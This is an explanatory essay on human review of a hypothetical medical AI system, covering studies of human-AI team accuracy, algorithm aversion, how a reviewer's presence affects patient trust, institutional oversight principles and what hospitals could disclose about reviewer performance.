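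The reviewer must also be able to recognise the error. This ability depends on the reviewer as well as the error, which may be why the most experienced readers resisted false aneurysm marks. Feedback can improve it, but only if the feedback shows whether the AI's answer was right.

The more accurate the AI is relative to the reviewer, the better the reviewer's judgement about when to override it has to be. When the AI is much more accurate, most disagreements are the reviewer's mistakes, so the break-even condition for overrides is hard to meet. A doctor who is less accurate than DocBot on average can still be useful if the hospital refers cases where the doctor has relevant information that DocBot lacks.

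This explanation fits the studies, but researchers have rarely varied all of these conditions in one experiment. Reviewers who are better than the AI at the task are usually also better at recognising its errors, so it is hard to separate the effects of these two abilities. An experiment could separate them by giving equally skilled doctors different amounts of information about the same patients.

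### From experiments to current AI systems

Two almost entirely separate sets of experiments, one mostly on older AI and the other on generative AI, found that people with AI do better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. This pattern probably holds outside the laboratory, but the size of the effects there is much less certain. Participants in a laboratory can't order another test or ask a colleague, which makes errors harder to catch than in a hospital. But they also know they are being watched and don't have to keep reviewing for years, which may make errors easier to catch.

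The experiments also lag behind the technology. *AutoAnalysis* includes only peer-reviewed studies, which take months or years to publish, so most of its participants probably used models that are now outdated. As AI improves, it will outperform humans on more tasks, and those are the tasks where reviewers have reduced performance most.

People may also make poorer use of an AI system as it improves. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) tested 127 people with a diagnostic aid and found that they used it less efficiently as it became more useful. Efficiency here means how close people came to the best result they could have achieved with the aid, so their decisions could still improve as the aid did, but by less than the aid made possible.

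Better AI may weaken the reviewer's other advantages too. Developers will fix the obvious errors first, leaving those that people find harder to see. Cusacovich and colleagues tested an assistant that listened to the consultation, which gave it much of the information that only the doctor used to have. Doctors will keep an advantage where they can examine the patient or notice something nobody has said aloud.

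Both meta-analyses measure average performance, but a reviewer who slightly lowers a strong system's average may still be worth having if they prevent a rare disaster. The hospital would need evidence that its reviewers prevent such disasters, because a reviewer who misses ordinary errors won't necessarily catch dangerous ones.

In *Human Oversight Done Right*, Walter (2023) proposes that the EU require such evidence for every high-risk use of AI, and that reviewers receive feedback on their past decisions. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine goes further and argues that nobody should use a system in its current form if human oversight can't prevent its biases. Requiring tests is sensible because the results differ so much between tasks. The stricter rule could do harm, since a system that reviewers can't improve may still be safer and fairer than the people it would replace. Regulators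 would do better to compare such a system with current practice and ask whether automatic checks or limits on its use could prevent the errors that reviewers miss.

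## How a human's presence changes willingness to trust

Most of BetterTogether's patients will never learn how often its doctors catch DocBot's mistakes. They have to judge the hospital by what it tells them, which may be only that a doctor reviews every plan. The doctors must decide whether to use DocBot at all. A human in the loop can make patients more willing to go along with the AI because someone else reviews its plans, and doctors more willing because they can change its answers themselves.

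### Reassurance that a person decides

Aoki (2021) studied trust from the patient's perspective in Japan, using AI-assisted nursing care plans. According to the review *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, people who read that humans would keep control of the decisions trusted the AI significantly more than people who were not told this. The experiment measured initial trust, before participants had any experience with the system. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, warn that such results may not apply to other times and places.

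*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) found no such benefit. In two experiments, 2,280 people read four short exchanges of medical questions and answers, for example about quitting smoking. Everyone saw the same answers, which ChatGPT had drafted and a physician had edited. Only the source label differed, naming a physician, an AI or both.

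People rated advice labelled as a physician's as more reliable and more empathetic than advice labelled as an AI's, by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation in the first experiment. Advice labelled as coming from both did no better than the AI's. In the second experiment, the "both" label described a chatbot whose answers a licensed doctor had revised and supplemented, which is close to what BetterTogether does. People were less willing to follow this advice than a doctor's. However, the label made no significant difference to how many saved a link to the fictitious service (19% for the doctor, 19% for the AI and 23% for both).

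Differences in wording may partly explain why these results conflict with Aoki's. Aoki's participants read that people would stay in charge, whereas the label in the second experiment described the chatbot as the source and the doctor as its editor. Reis and colleagues also think that how a hospital describes the AI's role may be crucial.

Trust probably also depends on what people compare the arrangement with. In *Patient Perceptions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey about documents for clinical trials, patients' trust was lowest when AI worked without people and highest when people worked without AI. Trust may therefore rise when a person is added to an AI system and fall when AI is added to a person's work. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports such a fall in an experiment with 1,276 adults. Physicians who used AI were rated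 less competent, trustworthy and empathetic, even if they used it only for administration. The average trustworthiness rating fell from 3.88 to between 3.61 and 3.66. BetterTogether may therefore appeal to patients more than the fully automated AutoMedica but still lose them to a hospital that uses no AI.

Other factors also influence trust, sometimes more than the label does. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026), people found a nurse's advice somewhat more credible than an AI's, but whether the advice seemed intuitive mattered more. If DocBot proposes a treatment that is right but surprising, a doctor's approval may not be enough to persuade the patient.

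### Being able to change the answer

The best-known evidence on people who choose for themselves whether to use a system comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016). Their earlier research had found that people often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if its mistakes are smaller than their own. In the new experiments, participants predicted how real American students had ranked in a mathematics test, on a scale from 0 to 100, using nine facts about each student. They could rely on their own forecasts or on those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 points on average. Some could also change the model's forecasts.

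| Changes allowed | Chose the model (288 people in a laboratory) | Chose the model (816 people online) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Any change to half the forecasts | 73% | not tested |
| Up to 10 points | 76% | 71% |
| Up to 5 points | not tested | 71% |
| Up to 2 points | not tested | 68% |

A two-point change can't do much about an average error of 17.5 points, and the people who had this option changed the forecasts by only 1.3 points on average. They seem to have wanted some control, but not much. A hospital could therefore persuade its doctors to accept an AI system by adding an override button that rarely improves a plan. The effect also applies to forecasts made by people. In another experiment, letting participants make small changes increased the share who chose another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and the share who chose an algorithm's from 46% to 69%.

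Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, had 292 people in Switzerland, about half of them students at a technical university, choose between forecasts from a model and from another person. Participants knew that both were equally accurate on average. They chose the model 66% of the time when they had to submit the forecast unchanged and 73% of the time when they could change it. But their changes slightly increased the average error, from 17.4 to 18.0 points. Those who could change the forecast were also more confident in their predictions than those who couldn't (48 out of 100 against 41).

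The participants changed 63% of the forecasts, so they did not simply approve what they saw. However, they changed the least accurate quarter slightly less often than the rest (60% against 64%), and by smaller amounts. Sele and Chugunova conclude that human monitors failed as an "emergency brake". That is true of this experiment, but the participants had only the facts the model had already used. The model's worst errors concerned students whose results didn't fit their profiles, so participants probably couldn't have spotted those errors from the information on the screen.

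The two teams drew different lessons about accuracy largely because their participants had different alternatives. In the Swiss experiment, people who turned down the model got forecasts that were just as good, so higher uptake could not improve accuracy. In the American ones, they fell back on their own forecasts, which were much worse. The third American experiment gives average errors of 24.5 points for people who chose their own forecasts, 18.2 for those who used the model unchanged and 17.9 for those who could change it by up to 10 points. Combining these with the laboratory uptake figures gives a rough estimate of the average error for everyone:

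- no changes allowed: 0.32 × 18.2 + 0.68 × 24.5 = 22.5
- changes up to 10 points: 0.76 × 17.9 + 0.24 × 24.5 = 19.5

With a rise in uptake that large, the group would still come out ahead if people's changes added three points to the model's error. With a rise of only seven percentage points, as in Switzerland, the 0.6 points lost to bad changes would roughly cancel the gain. (People chose their own method in the third experiment, so differences between the people may account for some of the differences in error.)

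Letting doctors override DocBot could therefore help patients even if the overrides are poor, as long as the doctors would otherwise refuse to use it and do worse alone. Dietvorst and colleagues recommend limiting how far people can change a forecast, because people who could change it freely did worse. Such a limit would be dangerous in a hospital, where a doctor who sees a dose ten times too high must be able to correct it fully. The researchers accept that large changes can help when people have information the model lacks.

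### What people expect a reviewer to do

Five reasons why people want a person involved recur in the research, but they can't be inferred from uptake figures. Each reason holds only if certain things are true of the reviewer.

Regulators emphasise error correction as a reason to involve a human reviewer. This works only if reviewers fix more outputs than they spoil, and in many experiments with accurate systems they have not.

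People also want to be able to appeal. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), a study in four countries, found that people thought algorithmic decisions lacked flexibility and compassion. In-Mind cites research in which people expected a human to be easier to persuade. A human reviewer is easier to persuade only if they hear the objection, have the power to change the decision and consider it afresh, so a doctor who approves a plan before the patient has said anything is not offering an appeal.

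A reviewer whose role is to explain DocBot's plan must know why DocBot proposed it or have independent reasons that would justify it. *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* (2025) suggests that health professionals can explain the AI to sceptical patients and reassure them by showing their own trust in it. This reassurance is meaningful if the doctor has seen how the tool performs. Otherwise, patients transfer their trust in the doctor to a tool that may not deserve it.

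*Stakeholder Perspectives on Trustworthy AI for Parkinson Disease Management* (2025) reports that several workshop participants said human oversight made them trust AI more, and it also raises the issue of accountability. Accountability requires a reviewer whom patients can identify, who answers for the result, and who has enough information, time and authority to prevent mistakes. If a hospital gives a doctor 15 seconds to review each treatment plan, the doctor can be blamed for an error but has little chance of preventing it.

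The last reason is empathy and attention to individual circumstances. In *Between Hope and Skepticism* (2026), a mother of a chronically ill child was happy for AI to remind her about medicines but wanted "a real doctor who can see and understand my child's unique needs" for serious choices. A reviewer can offer this only by meeting or talking to the family and letting what they learn affect the plan, because the child's record alone gives them no more contact with the child than DocBot has.

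These interviews and workshops involved small groups, so they show what some people hope for but not how common each hope is. A single reviewer may meet only some of these conditions. A doctor on a night shift might be good at catching wrong doses without speaking to a patient. Telling patients that a doctor reviews every plan would then be true, but it would mislead a patient who wanted to be heard.

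### Trust in a review that changes nothing

In their In-Mind article about DocBot, Langer, Baum and Laux argue that nominal human review, which changes nothing about the treatment, can be worse than no review because it leads patients to trust a system that is no more trustworthy than before. More hospitals may then adopt the system. Even a purely symbolic human role may increase trust by making the process feel familiar, much as a picture of a credit card does when people pay by phone.

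The reasoning is sound, but none of the experiments above varied how good the reviewer was. A direct test would tell some people that the reviewer catches 20% of errors and tell others 80%. If both groups trusted the system about equally, that would be strong evidence that people respond to the mere presence of a reviewer.

The harm from unwarranted trust also depends on what people would have done without it. In an invented example, 200 more patients accept DocBot's plans because they are told that a doctor signs every one, although the doctor never changes any. Treatment elsewhere would be right for 80% of these patients. The misplaced trust therefore leads to 20 more correct treatments if DocBot is right for 90% of them, and 20 fewer if it is right for only 70%. The patients can't tell which is the case, and either way they agreed because of a safeguard that didn't exist. They may also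 have skipped a second opinion that would have caught a mistake.

People may lose this kind of trust when they look more closely. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, asked people in the United Kingdom about AI in tax administration, welfare and bail decisions. Descriptions that stressed efficiency raised trust in government, although people felt they had less control. When the descriptions stressed that nobody could properly assess the AI's decisions, challenge them or go back to doing without it, both trust and people's sense of control fell sharply. The experiment did not test nominal review, but patients who learn that their doctor had no power to change a plan might well react the same way.

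### Organising oversight around distrust

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, assumes that reviewers will sometimes fail because they lack competence or have the wrong incentives. Laux bases the proposal on an idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. Citizens can trust officials because elections, courts and the separation of powers protect them if the officials turn out to be bad.

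Laux derives six principles for overseeing AI, mainly in public institutions. The examples in the table apply them to BetterTogether.

| Principle | Example |
|---|---|
| Justification | The hospital tests whether its doctors catch errors before relying on them to do so |
| Periodical mandates | Outside auditors serve fixed terms, so they needn't please the hospital to keep the work |
| Collective decisions | Three doctors decide disputed plans |
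| Limited competence of institutions | The department that runs DocBot has no say over the audit |
| Justiciability and accountability | Patients can complain, appeal and go to court |
| Transparency | The hospital publishes how the review works and how well |

Some of these principles conflict. Auditors who rotate are harder to capture but have less time to gain experience. Groups can cancel out individual errors or amplify shared ones, and Laux doubts that just two people would gain much from pooling their judgement. Laux expects the principles to improve incentives more than competence, which seems right because an independent auditor can expose a careless doctor but can't make an undetectable error visible. The scheme's main advantage is that patients would not have to rely on the diligence of a doctor they have never met.

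### Reviewers who do not improve accuracy

One reply is that accuracy is the wrong test. A patient might reasonably want a person to listen to an objection and take responsibility for refusing a treatment, even if DocBot would have made the same decision. Laux lists dignity, legitimacy and accountability among the purposes of oversight, and holds that oversight is essentially about keeping technology under human control. On this view, distrust of reviewers is a reason to organise their work better rather than remove them.

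Participants in the Swiss experiment were asked how far a human should always monitor algorithms that make important decisions. Their average answer was 75 out of 100, although their own changes had made the forecasts worse. Sele and Chugunova point out that the participants may not have known this, or may have been willing to give up some accuracy.

The reply is persuasive as long as the reviewer provides these things. A doctor who can't change a plan gives patients no way to contest it, and holding that doctor responsible for the outcome is also unfair to the doctor. The hospital should also be open about the loss in accuracy. In the invented example at the start, the doctors' review reduced the number of correct plans by three in every 1,000. Many patients might accept that to have a doctor who listens to them, but they can't make that choice if the hospital describes the review as a safety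 measure.

The hospital can sometimes avoid this drawback by separating the tasks, since a doctor who discusses plans with patients and hears their objections doesn't also have to approve every dose. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends on relationships between people, including those between professionals and the people their decisions affect. A hospital applying this idea might have its doctors spend less time on approval screens and more time talking with patients. For surgery and other irreversible treatment, the conversation has to come before the decision, since an appeal afterwards would be too late.

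### What an operator should disclose

Outsiders can't judge a review if the operator tells them only that it exists. Laux wants operators to reveal whether human involvement is real and whether the reviewers themselves use AI, and to publish test results in a form ordinary people can understand. Laux also thinks technical standards should require disclosure of how well reviewers perform. BetterTogether might publish the following (invented) figures.

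| Item | Disclosure | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| DocBot's accuracy without review | 90% | How many errors are there to catch? |
| Share of plans reviewed | 100% | Will a doctor see my plan? |
| Authority | Doctors can change or reject any plan | Could an objection succeed? |
| Time per plan | Median of 90 seconds | Could the doctor have read the record? |
| Override rate in normal work | 8.8% | Do doctors ever disagree with DocBot? |
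| Tested detection rate | 84 of 120 planted errors (70%) | How many errors do doctors catch? |
| Right plans overridden in tests | 2% | How much harm does the review do? |
| Appeals | 40 heard, 9 plans changed | Does it help to complain? |

The figures are most useful together because outsiders can check them against each other. Out of 1,000 plans, 100 are wrong, and doctors would be expected to override 70 of those and 18 of the 900 right ones. The total of 88 matches the published override rate of 8.8%. If every replacement for a wrong plan is right, the review raises accuracy from 90% to 95.2%.

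If the hospital instead reported the same test results but an override rate of 1%, the doctors couldn't be catching 70% of errors in their normal work. Ten overrides in 1,000 plans can correct at most ten of the 100 errors. Perhaps the doctors knew when they were being tested, or the planted errors were too easy. An outsider could find this mismatch with simple arithmetic, but only if the hospital published its test results, its override rate and DocBot's accuracy. An independent auditor should choose the planted errors, since a hospital that publishes its score has a reason to pick obvious ones.

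Disclosure may not change many people's minds. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a Belgian experiment in which general information about ethical AI had little effect on citizens' trust, while their existing attitudes to privacy, government and AI mattered more. A measured detection rate might have more influence because it is much more specific than a statement about ethics. Disclosure is meant to make trust appropriate, so if doctors catch only 20% of errors, publishing that figure ought to reduce trust.

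Few patients will study a table like this, but regulators, journalists and patients' groups can do it for them. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt suggest that people who can't assess experts' knowledge can still look at how the experts behave, for example whether they accept outside review. The patients themselves could get a short notice:

"A doctor reads every plan that DocBot proposes and can change it. In tests, our doctors caught about seven out of ten planted errors. You can ask a doctor to explain or reconsider your plan."

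If the doctors read only the plans that DocBot refers to them, the notice has to say so.
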